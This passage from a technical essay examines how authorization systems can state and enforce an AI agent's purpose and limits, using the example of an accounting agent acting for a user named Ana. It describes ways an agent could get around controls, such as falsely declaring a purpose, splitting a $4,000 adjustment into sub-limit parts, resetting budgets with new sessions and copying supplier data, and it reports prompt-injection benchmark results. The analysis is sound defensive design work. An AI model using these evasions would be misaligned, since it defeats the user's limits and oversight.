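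AAuth is also an individual proposal. Version 11 appeared on 25 September 2026 and expires on 29 March 2027. Hardt lists four implementations, in TypeScript, .NET, Python and Java, and calls them all exploratory. Missions don't appear in any of their descriptions, so the mission design has had much less practical testing than basic token exchange. Version 11 also changed how tokens refer to missions.

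*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), a separate draft from April 2026, made AAuth missions an optional layer under a "Mission Authority" that approved the agent's proposals. That draft was due to expire on 4 October 2026. The main protocol now defines missions and gives the Mission Authority's role to the person server.

An unrelated proposal by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White is also called AAuth, short for Agentic Authorization. It extends OAuth 2.1 for agents that talk to people by phone or text message and collect identifying details during the conversation. Software that supports one AAuth won't work with the other.

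## Whether a credential can state and enforce a purpose

On 9 February, Ana's agent reads invoice 2291, a $412 bill from a packaging supplier, and matches it with a payment from her bank. The next day it reads the same invoice again and copies the sales manager's email address into a marketing list for another company. The accounting service receives an identical request both times:

```
GET /invoices/2291
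```

Both requests carry a valid token for `invoices.read`, and the invoice date falls within the quarter. A check on the resource and the action therefore allows both, although Ana's fifth condition (use supplier data only for reconciliation) forbids the second use.

Privacy rules contain many conditions like hers. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) divides them into two classes. A *prohibitive rule* excludes a particular purpose, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of stored emails for marketing. An *exclusivity rule* excludes every purpose except those on a list, as when US health privacy law lets hospitals use records for treatment and billing but not for gossip. Ana's condition is an exclusivity rule, so it also excludes misuses she has never thought of.

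Software can deal with a purpose at three points:

- **Declaring** it means that someone states the purpose and a system records it.
- **Checking** it means that a system decides whether a request is consistent with the purpose.
- **Controlling later use** means restricting what the agent does with the invoice once it has a copy.

A token can help declare a purpose and check it. The accounting service cannot control how the invoice is used after sending it, so that requires other tools, which the next section covers.

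### A purpose label for the record

The mission proposal in McGuinness's draft has an optional `purpose` field, which holds an identifier such as `urn:example:purpose:reconcile`. The authorization server records this label but must not use it to work out permissions, widen them or decide whether to grant them. A company may use the label in its logs, or in separate policies that don't change the permissions.

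McGuinness's design asks the agent for a purpose and then ignores it. He doesn't defend this rule at length, but the rest of the design suggests a reason. The agent writes the purpose label, and McGuinness treats everything in the proposal as untrusted. If `reconcile` gave access to more invoices than other labels, any agent that wanted those invoices would write `reconcile`. Refusing requests based on the label would work no better, because it would block an agent that honestly declared `marketing` but not one that lied about its purpose.

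The label also has no fixed meaning. McGuinness leaves its definition to each company or to a registry, so one server might count chasing a late payment as reconciliation and another might not. Showing the label as a limit could mislead people. If Ana saw "only for reconciliation" on her consent screen, she would probably think something was stopping the agent from building a marketing list.

The label is still useful as evidence, because the `intent_hash` covers it. If Ana discovers the marketing list, she can show that the agent had declared a different purpose. She would have to get that record from the authorization server, because the `mission` claim in the agent's tokens doesn't include the label and the accounting service never receives it.

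### Matching purposes against a shared list

Database researchers have tried giving purpose labels more power. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, attach purposes to the data and require every query to have one too. The purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top. A tree for Ana's accounting service might look like this:

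```
any purpose
  administration
    reconciliation
    tax
  marketing
    own offers
    third-party offers
```

Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. The database then applies these rules to the purpose of a query:

1. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree.
2. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it *and* everything above it.
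3. The query passes if its purpose is allowed and not prohibited. A prohibition overrides a permission.

Suppose the service allows queries of supplier addresses for any purpose except third-party offers. It would accept a query for tax purposes or for the firm's own offers, but reject one for marketing in general, because that could include third-party offers. Ana's condition is simpler because it allows only reconciliation.

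The query includes its purpose, as in `SELECT email FROM suppliers FOR marketing`, and the database leaves out data that the purpose doesn't allow. Purpose labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. Byun and colleagues store each purpose as a bit in a binary number, so the database needs only two quick operations to compare the query's purpose with a label.

It is much harder to find out what a query is really for. Byun and colleagues consider three ways:

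- **The user states the purpose.** This is easy to build, but they acknowledge that it relies completely on the user's honesty. Their system works this way, and they were planning to add a check on the user's role, job and location.
- **Each program has a registered purpose.** This suits a program that does one job. It doesn't suit a complex program that uses data for several purposes, and most AI agents are of that kind.
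- **The system infers the purpose from the context.** If someone in the shipping department looks up an address with the shipping program during working hours, they are probably shipping something.

Checking the user's role doesn't solve the problem either. Tschantz and colleagues point out that a person in the right role can still use the data for something else. Ana's agent has the right role on both days, so it would pass a role check both times.

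Matching does catch honest mistakes, which may well be more common than lying. Suppose the company that runs the agent adds a feature that compares prices across its customers, and nobody thinks about Ana's condition. The agent would declare `price comparison`, and the database would reject the request.

### How genomics matches purposes

The most developed shared list of purposes comes from medical research, where biobanks have to respect what donors agreed to. In 2019, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved the *Data Use Ontology*, a short list of standard terms for permitted uses, arranged from general to specific. According to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, more than 200,000 datasets were labeled with these terms by late 2021.

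Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, explain how a request works in the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software built on the ontology:

1. The custodian of a dataset labels it with terms that match the donors' consent forms.
2. A researcher who wants the data picks terms that describe the planned project.
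3. DUOS checks whether the project's terms fall under the dataset's terms. Health research falls under general research, so a health project can use a dataset labelled for general research. A dataset labelled only for health research wouldn't match a general project.
4. A *data access committee*, the group of people responsible for the dataset, sees the software's suggestion and makes the decision.

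The software agreed with the human committee on all 51 requests compared. This is encouraging, but with only 51 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%. Two of the four authors also work at the Broad Institute, which runs DUOS. Rahimzadeh and colleagues want human committees to keep reviewing projects that are hard to describe in standard terms, applicants without an institution behind them, and research that could harm a community.

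The software and the committees both compared the researcher's stated purpose with the donors' consent, and for Ana, what they agreed about matters more than the number. Neither observed what the researcher did with the data afterwards, so the result is evidence that software can check a stated purpose, but not that researchers keep to it.

Genomics also has a credential for the next step. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* describes a digital passport made up of *visas*, which state a researcher's role and the datasets that committees have let the researcher use. The passport lets one organisation rely on another's decision. But a visa for a dataset states only the committee's decision, and in that respect it resembles `invoices.read`. The ontology and the passports weren't yet connected in 2021.

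Researchers have reasons to stay honest that an AI agent lacks. They apply for data under their own names, usually through an institution, and sign agreements about how they will use it. A committee also has time to consider each project, since one approval covers months of work. Members of these committees seem to value software largely for its records. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey in which 86% named record keeping and auditability as a benefit of using software in their work, while 63% named faster processing.

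Accounting companies could probably agree on a list of common purposes too, because bookkeeping tasks are similar everywhere. With that list, every service Ana uses could read her condition, but it would still have to trust the agent.

### Translating the purpose into limits

Another approach is to work out what reconciliation requires and give the agent only that. To match an invoice with a payment, the agent needs the invoice's number, date and amount, the order it belongs to and the supplier's name. It doesn't need anyone's email address. Ana's permission might then look like this (the type and the last two fields are invented):

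```
{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "fields": ["number", "date", "amount", "order", "supplier_name"],
  "unmatched_only": true
}
```

Either of the last two fields would stop the agent on 10 February. The accounting service would refuse to return invoice 2291 because the agent had matched it the day before. Even if the service returned it, the copy would contain no address. The service can enforce both limits without determining why the agent requested the invoice.

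But the limits only approximate the purpose. They let the agent see names and amounts, which is enough for it to tell a competitor what Ana pays for packaging. They also stop it from looking up a supplier's email address, which it would have good reason to do if the supplier forgot to send an invoice and the agent needed to ask for it.

Different servers may also translate the same purpose into different permissions. A possible remedy, which McGuinness mentions as future work, is a registry of standard task types for a particular industry, each with a template of permissions. "Reconcile supplier invoices" would then lead to similar permissions at any company that used the registry.

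Templates are also a shared list of purposes, but a safer one. In a system that matches labels, an agent gains by declaring whichever purpose opens the most data. With templates, an agent that falsely chose "reconcile supplier invoices" would get only the fields that reconciliation requires, which don't include email addresses. Ana would also see the resulting permissions before she approved them. Templates that suit most firms would be hard to write, since one firm's agent may email suppliers every week and another's may never do so.

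### Hardt and McGuinness on supervision

The remaining option is to let someone judge each request. Hardt uses scopes and ordinary policy rules for authorization questions that software can answer the same way every time, such as whether an agent has the `data.read` scope. He gives the person server the questions that call for judgement, such as whether an agent should open a personnel database given what it is trying to do.

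Hardt deliberately keeps missions in plain text rather than a policy language. He argues that which access is appropriate depends on context and changes over time, so no predefined vocabulary can capture it. Only the person server has enough context to judge whether access is appropriate. Sending the mission to a service such as Ana's accounting company would expose her plans and, in Hardt's view, falsely suggest that the service could enforce the mission.

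Hardt standardises what information the supervisor (Ana or software acting for her) receives, but not how the supervisor decides, so the quality of the protection depends on who or what fills that role.

McGuinness objects that a text can show which mission a request belongs to, but not whether the mission permits the request. Two companies can use the mission's hash to confirm that they mean the same mission and still disagree about what it permits. The problem gets worse when an agent passes on part of its authority. A server can assert that the subagent's permission is narrower than the original, but nobody can prove this by comparing two prose descriptions. Structured permissions make it provable through the subset rule.

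He wrote this about an early version of AAuth, but missions in version 11 are still plain text. He also accepts much of Hardt's practical case. He doesn't think a universal permission language is achievable yet, and he expects systems to start with text and add structure as people learn which limits they need to share.

Ana's fifth condition supports part of each argument. Supervisors might disagree about whether an agent that emails a supplier about a missing invoice is doing reconciliation, and Ana's sentence doesn't settle the matter, which is McGuinness's point. But his test doesn't detect the marketing list. The 10 February request is for a resource, an action and a date range that Ana approved, so it would pass the subset rule under `invoices.read`.

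Hardt's supervisor would have the information to object but might never get the chance, because the person server reviews requests for tokens, and on 10 February the agent can use a token it already obtained for reconciliation. The supervisor is useful when the misuse requires new access. If the accounting service kept suppliers' contact details in a separate directory with its own scope, the agent would have to request that scope and give a reason.

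The table compares the four approaches. It assumes that Ana's permission covers the directory except under translated limits, and that the agent needs a new token to open the directory.

| What the agent does | Label for the record | Matching against a list | Translated limits | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an address from an invoice it has to read anyway | Allowed | Allowed | Impossible if the service hides addresses | Not noticed |
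| Requests the directory and declares "marketing" | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Probably refused |
| Wants the directory for marketing but declares "reconciliation" | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Depends on how convincing its reason is |
| Requests the directory to ask about a missing invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Probably allowed |

Translated limits are the only approach that reliably stops an agent that lies, but also the only one that blocks the legitimate request. For Ana, a leak is worse than a wrongful refusal, because a refused agent can ask her in the morning, but she can't get her suppliers' addresses back once another company has them. She would be better off with tight limits by default and a supervisor who can approve exceptions.

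### When an action is for a purpose

All four approaches rely on "for reconciliation" having a clear meaning. Tschantz and colleagues formally define an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

Their example is a physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record to that practice, and the hospital wants to know whether he did it for treatment or for profit. If he couldn't make a diagnosis from the X-ray alone, sending the record was part of a good plan for treatment, and it counts as being for treatment even if the test then failed. If the X-ray already showed the problem and a second opinion wouldn't have improved the diagnosis, sending the record added nothing to the treatment and so can't have been for it.

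To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of planning. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a score for how much each action serves the purpose. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here *r* is the immediate score, *P* is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and *V* is the value of the best plan from there. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. An action can be for the purpose only if no other action in that state has a higher value. Tschantz and colleagues add that the action must not be redundant, which excludes pointless steps that do not lower the value.

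In a small version for invoice 2291, matching the invoice with its payment scores 10, everything else scores 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent can't make the match until it has read the invoice. Its actions always succeed, so the probabilities can be left out.

| When the agent reads the invoice | Value of reading | Value of the best alternative | Can the read be for reconciliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it knows the amount | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0, because it can't make the match | Yes |
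| When it knows the amount but hasn't made the match | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10, by making the match now | No |
| After it has made the match | 0 | 0, by stopping | No, because the read is redundant |

Now suppose the purpose is marketing, and collecting a new address scores 5. Reading the invoice for the first time then scores 5 and stopping scores 0, so the best plan for marketing also begins with that read. The read on 9 February therefore fits both purposes, and no analysis of that request could show which one it served.

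The agent had already made the match before the read on 10 February, so under this model that read can't have been for reconciliation. Only its place in the sequence distinguishes it from the identical request on 9 February. A slightly smarter agent would have copied the address on 9 February and left a single innocent-looking read in the log.

### What people mean by purpose

Earlier systems tended to treat an action as a violation if it didn't further the stated purpose. Tschantz and colleagues tested that idea against their own by analysing 187 people's answers to an online survey. Each participant read four stories about a hospital employee who shares a patient's record with a specialist. The hospital's policy allows this only for treatment. The stories varied in what the employee was planning and whether the treatment worked.

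| Employee's plan | Did the treatment work? | Participants who said the employee obeyed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | No | 17% |

The plan made far more difference than the result. So even if Ana's books balanced perfectly at the end of March, most people would still say the agent broke her condition if it had also been collecting addresses. But the survey described the employee's plan to participants, and Tschantz and colleagues note that this may have led them to think about purposes in terms of plans. Ana's accounting service gets no description of the agent's plan.

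### What an auditor can conclude from a log

The auditor sees actions but not plans, so the method works by elimination. The auditor lists every sequence of actions that an agent working only on reconciliation might have taken, and compares each with the log. If none fits, the agent broke the rule. A fit doesn't prove that the agent obeyed, because another purpose could have led to the same actions. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone has obeyed an exclusivity rule, but they find some comfort in knowing that the person is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is less comforting for Ana, because the harm comes from a copied address that the accounting service's log doesn't show.

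Even a proof of violation can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. My small example assumes the agent remembers what it reads. A real agent might lose its notes between sessions and have to read invoice 2291 again, or the accountant might ask it to double-check the amount. An auditor whose model left out those possibilities would accuse an honest agent.

The calculation can also become too large. In tests on a small laptop, each check took between 4 and 70 minutes on a model with 16,250 states, which described a physician who could remember only three earlier actions. If each of Ana's 100 invoices could be unread, read or matched, a single model of all 100 would have 3¹⁰⁰ states, a number with 48 digits. The auditor could instead model each invoice separately, but would then miss patterns that appear only across many invoices.

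Agents with several purposes are even harder to audit. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) note that most people try to satisfy several purposes at once, and that a single plan can contain actions for different ones. They attribute part of the difficulty to how little is known about human planning. An AI agent often writes out its plan before it acts, which might help an auditor, but it could leave the marketing list out of that plan. McGuinness treats checking an agent's stated reasoning as a separate problem that his design doesn't solve.

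Other researchers have looked for parts of the problem that software can handle. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, write purpose rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that a system can enforce them during the work. For Ana, such a rule might let the agent read an invoice only while there is an unmatched payment that the invoice could explain. An older proposal, which Tschantz and colleagues call practical but unreliable, compares each request with earlier ones for the same declared purpose and flags the unusual ones. It would probably flag an agent that read 300 invoices to match 12 payments. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that automatically checks conditions about time and returns conditions about purpose for someone to check by other means.

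Ana could make the auditor's job easier by adding a prohibitive rule, such as "never use supplier data for marketing". An auditor can sometimes prove that an agent obeyed such a rule by showing that no plan for the forbidden purpose fits the log. If the accounting service removed the addresses from every invoice it sent, the agent's reads would have been useless for building an email list, and the auditor could rule out that purpose without knowing the agent's intentions.

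## Conditions that depend on circumstances and on what happens to the data

Two of Ana's conditions concern context. The agent must ask first if a supplier's bank details have changed, and it may send the summary only to her accountant. Whether it complies depends on facts that can change after the authorization server issues a token. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, argues that delegated authority fails when the agent acts, not when the authority is issued.

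### When a supplier's bank details change

In the example from 4 January, a supplier's bank details changed at 09:20 while the agent held a token valid until 10:00. Changed details are a common sign of invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks customers to pay into a new account. If the agent matched such a payment with an invoice, the theft would look like an ordinary payment in Ana's books.

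The authorization server could put Ana's rule in the token, along with a fingerprint of the bank details at 09:00. But it can't include whether those details changed later. A five-minute token would shorten the time in which a change could be missed, but only if the authorization server looked up every supplier's record before each refresh.

The accounting service already has those records, so it can do the check itself:

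1. On 1 January, the service saves a fingerprint of each supplier's bank details.
2. The agent asks to post an adjustment for a supplier.
3. The service compares the supplier's current details with the fingerprint.
4. If they match, it posts the adjustment. If they don't, it refuses and tells the agent to get Ana's approval.
5. Ana phones the supplier on a number she already has. If the change is genuine, she approves it and the service saves a new fingerprint.

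The service should compare and post in a single database operation, so that nobody can change the details in between. This is harder when one company knows the fact and another performs the action. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, a post on McGuinness's blog about checking missions when the agent acts, shows a sample approval that expires after ten seconds, but a fact could still change within that time.

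A fraudster might also leave the supplier's record alone and print a new account number on an invoice, so the service should check the invoice's number against the record. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and information with the authority to approve something. An email about a supplier's new bank is a good reason to stop and ask Ana, but it should never be enough to update the fingerprint, so that a fake email leads at worst to an unnecessary question.

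Permission can also depend on other circumstances. Ibrahim and Li's system attaches conditions to the stored record of a delegation and checks them at each request. In one example, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network.

### The five parts of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of *contextual integrity* to explain why people object to some uses of information and not others. A patient will tell a doctor about an illness, but would object if the doctor told the patient's employer. The information is the same in both cases, so labelling it "private" doesn't explain the difference. Under the theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information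 and the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence".

Ana's fourth condition looks like this in those five parts:

| Part | In Ana's condition | Can a token hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent | Yes, by naming the agent and tying the token to its key |
| Recipient | Her accountant | Partly. It can hold an address, but can't show that the address is still her accountant's |
| Subject | Ana's firm and its suppliers | Partly. It names Ana, but the suppliers appear only in the summary |
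| Type of information | The reconciliation summary | Only as a label. It can't show that an attached file really is the summary |
| Terms of transmission | To the accountant only, presumably in confidence | Only as a label, because they cover what the accountant does afterwards |

Ana's sentence specified only the recipient and the type. She hadn't considered whether the accountant may pass the summary on to, say, a tax adviser, and writing out the other parts raises that question.

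The theory takes its norms from the setting, so a supplier could reasonably object to a data flow that Ana had approved. Relying on these norms makes the theory hard to implement in software, because people haven't yet settled what they expect of AI agents that handle business records.

The recipient is the easiest part to enforce, but McGuinness's standard limit for it, `recipient_domain`, only restricts messages to one internet domain. If the accountant's firm has its own domain, the agent can send the summary to anyone there, and if she uses a free mail service, to any of that service's customers. McGuinness leaves to future work a general way to narrow such values, for example to a list of exact recipients. Until then, a mail provider could define its own field for a single address.

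A fixed address can reach the wrong person when people change jobs. If the accountant leaves on 15 March and a colleague takes over her mailbox, the summary will go to the colleague because the address is still approved. The mail provider could instead look up "Ana's accountant" in Ana's address book whenever the agent sends something, so Ana would only have to update one entry. But anyone who could edit the address book could redirect the summary, so the agent must not have permission to edit it. The provider also has to do the lookup when the message leaves the queue because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a changed contact can invalidate a queued message.

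### What a check needs to know

Context conditions differ in how much the software has to know to check them:

| What the check needs | Example from Ana's work | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | Is the summary going to the approved address? | The mail provider, using the token |
| Current facts | Have the supplier's bank details changed? | Whoever keeps the supplier's record |
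| Earlier actions | How much has the agent already posted today? | A system that records every posting |
| Origin of the data | Does this email contain text from an invoice? | A system that follows data through the agent |

The top row is the only one for which a token can supply everything the service needs. Even a short condition may involve several rows. To enforce "only to her accountant", software must check the address in the request against current information about who her accountant is. It must also know where the data came from, because the agent could paste the summary into an email to someone else.

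### A $4,000 adjustment in nine parts

Because Ana's $500 limit applies to each adjustment separately, the agent can post $4,000 as nine adjustments of about $444 each. McGuinness's `max_amount` doesn't limit the total either.

A token can't keep a running total, since its contents are fixed and several subagents may be working at once. In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) adds that a signed token alone can't handle retries safely or distinguish an action that never happened from one whose outcome is unknown.

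The accounting service can keep the total, but it has to be careful about timing. Suppose Ana sets a daily limit of $2,000 and the agent has used $1,600 when two subagents each ask to post $300. If the service reads the total for both requests before updating it, both will pass and the total will reach $2,200. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* therefore requires the system that keeps the total to reserve or charge each amount in one indivisible step. For Ana, it could work like this:

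1. The service reserves $300 for one subagent, which brings the total to $1,900. The other request would bring it to $2,200, so the service refuses it.
2. If the posting succeeds, the $300 stays in the total. If it fails, the service subtracts it.
3. If the service can't tell what happened, it keeps the reservation until it finds out.
4. If a subagent retries, it sends the same identifier as before, so the service doesn't post or count the adjustment twice.

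At 12 postings a minute, this limit would cut the most a runaway agent could post in a day from $8.64 million to $2,000.

The daily limit still wouldn't stop the $4,000 adjustment, because the agent could spread the nine parts over three days. A limit for each invoice would work better. If every posting had to name the invoice it corrected, and the postings for each invoice had to total less than $500, the service would refuse the second part. This is probably closer to what Ana meant. Both the daily and invoice totals should ignore plus and minus signs, or the agent could make room for more postings by adding $450 and then subtracting it.

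### Session history in Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts these checks in a *gateway*, a program that every tool call has to pass through. The model can't alter the gateway's records. For each action, the gateway checks that:

- it knows which agent is acting and who appointed it
- the action is within the agent's scope and budgets, and doesn't form a forbidden combination with its earlier actions
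- the request belongs to this task and isn't a replay from another one
- a high-impact action has a single-use approval
- the log is available to record the action
- the action fits the task that the person declared at the start

The gateway refuses the action if any of these checks fails.

The most original conditions forbid combinations of actions. The gateway records the types of action the agent has taken in the current session. A rule might forbid an agent that has read confidential documents from sending anything outside the company. An agent could try to get around this rule by copying the documents into a file and sharing the file internally, so the gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading, writing, then sending internally.

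Ana's accountant works outside her firm, so a rule against reading and then sending would block the summary. Muruaga lets the declared task override a forbidden pair if the task explicitly authorizes both types of action. The gateway would then let the agent read invoices and send email, and would have to protect the summary by restricting where the email could go. It can limit each type of action to certain resources, but it doesn't inspect the details of each call, so it can restrict the recipient only if it treats the recipient's address as the resource.

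Muruaga sets six budgets:

- the depth of delegation
- the total *blast radius*, a score for potential damage
- the number of irreversible actions
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations across different domains
- computing cost

None of them is a total in dollars. The closest Ana could get would be to give each posting a fixed damage score. If each posting scored 0.1 and the ceiling were 0.8, the gateway would refuse the ninth posting. But a $5 adjustment would use as much of the budget as a $499 one.

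A subagent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by appointing one, as it could under the spending limits in Prakash's protocol.

An agent can get a new budget by starting a new session. If Ana's agent started a session every day, a limit of eight postings per session would allow 720 in the quarter, worth almost $360,000. The forbidden combinations have the same gap, since Muruaga acknowledges that an agent can read data in one session and send it in the next. These gaps may be acceptable for a task that takes an hour, but a standing consent runs across many sessions, so its history and budgets should be tracked for the whole grant.

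*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that limits the resources agents can acquire, such as credentials, rented computers or other agents. The system adds up the resources held under all grants with the same issuer, controlling party and policy version, so a new grant doesn't reset the limits. A refund doesn't automatically restore the allowance either, because refunding a service doesn't destroy the credential that came with it.

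### Following the data through the agent

Muruaga's gateway can detect that an agent read an invoice and later sent an email, but not whether the email contained anything from the invoice. *Information-flow control* can detect this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along whenever software copies or combines the data.

It could have caught the marketing list that the agent built from invoice 2291 on 10 February:

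1. The accounting service sends the invoice with a label that says its contents may go only to Ana and her accountant.
2. The agent copies the sales manager's email address, and the copy keeps the label.
3. The agent adds the address to a list, and the list gets the label too.
4. The agent tries to send the list to another company. The software compares the label with the recipient and blocks the message.

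The software doesn't need the agent's reason for wanting the address. It would have worked just as well on 9 February, when the agent had a legitimate reason to read the invoice.

McGuinness acknowledges that the permissions in his draft can't express the rule that an agent "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents". Each permission covers an action on a resource, so an agent with permission to read one thing and write another can carry data between them. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can exploit this without exceeding the approved permissions. McGuinness expects checks at the moment of action to limit such leaks, but says stopping them completely would require a separate layer that tracks the data.

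Surapani and colleagues describe the two kinds of record such a decision needs. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it can go. A supplier's mailbox should appear in both, since the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain hostile instructions. In their review of 89 sources, they identify the main unsolved problems as enforcement at the moment of action and limits on the combined effect of separate actions.

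Language models make labels hard to use. An ordinary program keeps values separate, so a label can follow each one. A model takes in all its input together, and any sentence it writes might contain information from any document it has read, so it is safest to assume that its output carries all the labels. Under that assumption, after reading one invoice, Ana's agent could write only to her and her accountant, and couldn't ask a supplier about a missing bill.

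Muruaga considers detailed tracking infeasible for agents whose inner workings are hidden, and offers forbidden combinations as a rough substitute. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, is meant to give finer control by separating the steps of a plan from the data they handle. It derives the steps from the user's request, so text in an invoice can supply an amount but can't add a step that emails the amount to a stranger.

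Someone also has to decide which labelled data may leave. Ana's summary is meant to contain supplier data. She could approve a template with the invoice number, the supplier's name and the difference found, and have ordinary software fill it in. A summary in the model's own words would probably be more useful to the accountant, but someone would need to check it for details such as account numbers.

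### A new policy for each task

Ana is unlikely to write all these rules herself. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, uses a language model to write a policy for each task and ordinary software to enforce it. The model receives only context that the designers have marked as trusted, so instructions hidden in an email can't influence the policy.

For Ana's agent, the trusted context might include her six conditions, her list of suppliers and her address book. The resulting policy for that day's work could allow email only to her accountant's current address. This is more flexible than a token issued in January, because the next day's policy would use the updated address book.

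But a model would be interpreting Ana's consent again every day. She might read the first policy carefully, but she probably wouldn't read 90 of them. Deciding what to trust is also difficult. Invoices clearly don't qualify, but Ana's supplier list contains names and notes that the suppliers may have provided. And if the policy uses only trusted context, it can't reflect what the agent learns while working. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, DRIFT, that can revise its limits as the agent works. That helps with surprises such as the unpaid December invoice, but whatever approves the revisions becomes a target for hidden instructions.

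### Violations stopped and tasks lost

Muruaga tested the Bounded Agents gateway on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. To test the gateway and not the model's resistance to tricks, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This gave 609 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
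|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task. The other four involved reading and then deleting, a combination nobody had forbidden.

This works only if the rules are complete. On InjecAgent, another set of tests, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Even with the full rules, 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm got through, because each needed only one permitted action. A false $400 adjustment in Ana's books would be an attack of this kind.

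The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga measured how many tasks an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in 949 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Setting | No gateway | Gateway, with a simulated person giving approvals | Gateway, nobody available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
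| Average change in percentage points | – | −8.6 | −13.9 |

The last column matters most for standing consent, because Ana's agent often works while she is asleep. In banking, the setting closest to hers, the agent lost more than a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Some of those tasks might succeed in the morning if the agent could wait for her approval.

The gateway made 99% of its decisions in 0.24 milliseconds or less, excluding network delays. Setting it up took more effort, because someone had to sort each setting's tools into types of action and write 3 to 7 forbidden pairs and 2 to 8 longer sequences. All the tests were simulations. The attacker's call always came at the same point, so a patient attacker who adapted to refusals might do better.

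Zhu and Wang's tests cover what happens when an agent receives a new resource. In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one computer with read-only access. The payment is correct, but the provider returns a credential with administrator rights. Their system quarantines every new resource, determines what it can actually do, and releases it only if those capabilities fit the agent's limits.

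They ran 60 scripted sequences of events. The system accepted all 20 safe ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with real container software, which runs programs in isolation, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. These results show that the rules work on cases the designers thought of but, unlike Muruaga's, not how many ordinary tasks the system would block.

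### Who does the checking

All these checks need an observer that Ana can trust, with current facts and a view of what the agent does. The candidates see different parts of the work:

| Observer | What it sees | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting service | Postings and supplier records | Doesn't see what the agent does with an invoice afterwards |
| Mail provider | Recipients and messages | Doesn't know where the text came from |
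| The company that runs the agent | Nearly everything | It is the company whose agent Ana wants to check |
| Separate gateway | Every request that passes through it | Another company learns about all of Ana's work |

A separate gateway must also control every route from the agent to the internet, because the agent could send data out unseen through any route that bypasses it. Zhu and Wang therefore assume that all the actions they protect pass through their system. They also keep the real credentials away from the agent, so it can't contact a provider directly.

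*What Runtime Enforcement Adds* compares places to put the component that makes the decisions. If the component runs next to the server that stores the mission, it has the freshest information about whether Ana's approval still stands, but it goes down when that server does. Running it inside each service is faster, but every service must receive updates about the mission. Muruaga's gateway blocks actions when it can't write to its log, so a logging failure would stop the agent even if everything else worked.

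The log is itself a privacy risk. By the end of the quarter, it would record thousands of postings, the invoices the agent read, and the people it wrote to. A thief would learn far more about Ana's business from this log than from any one token. The log could store hashes of the details instead, but short values are easy to guess. A computer could try all 49,999 possible amounts under $500 in a moment.

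Ana can avoid some of this by giving each check to a company that already has the information. The accounting service can compare bank details and keep the totals, and the mail provider can check the recipient. Neither company would learn much new. But tracking supplier data through the agent happens on the computers of the company that runs the agent, so Ana would have to trust that company to do it or move the agent to a system that she or someone else controls.

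## Obtaining the person's approval and keeping proof of it

All these checks compare the agent's actions with what Ana approved on the consent screen on 1 January. A valid token is evidence that the server recorded an approval from someone signed in as Ana, but not that she read or understood the text.

### What people remember allowing

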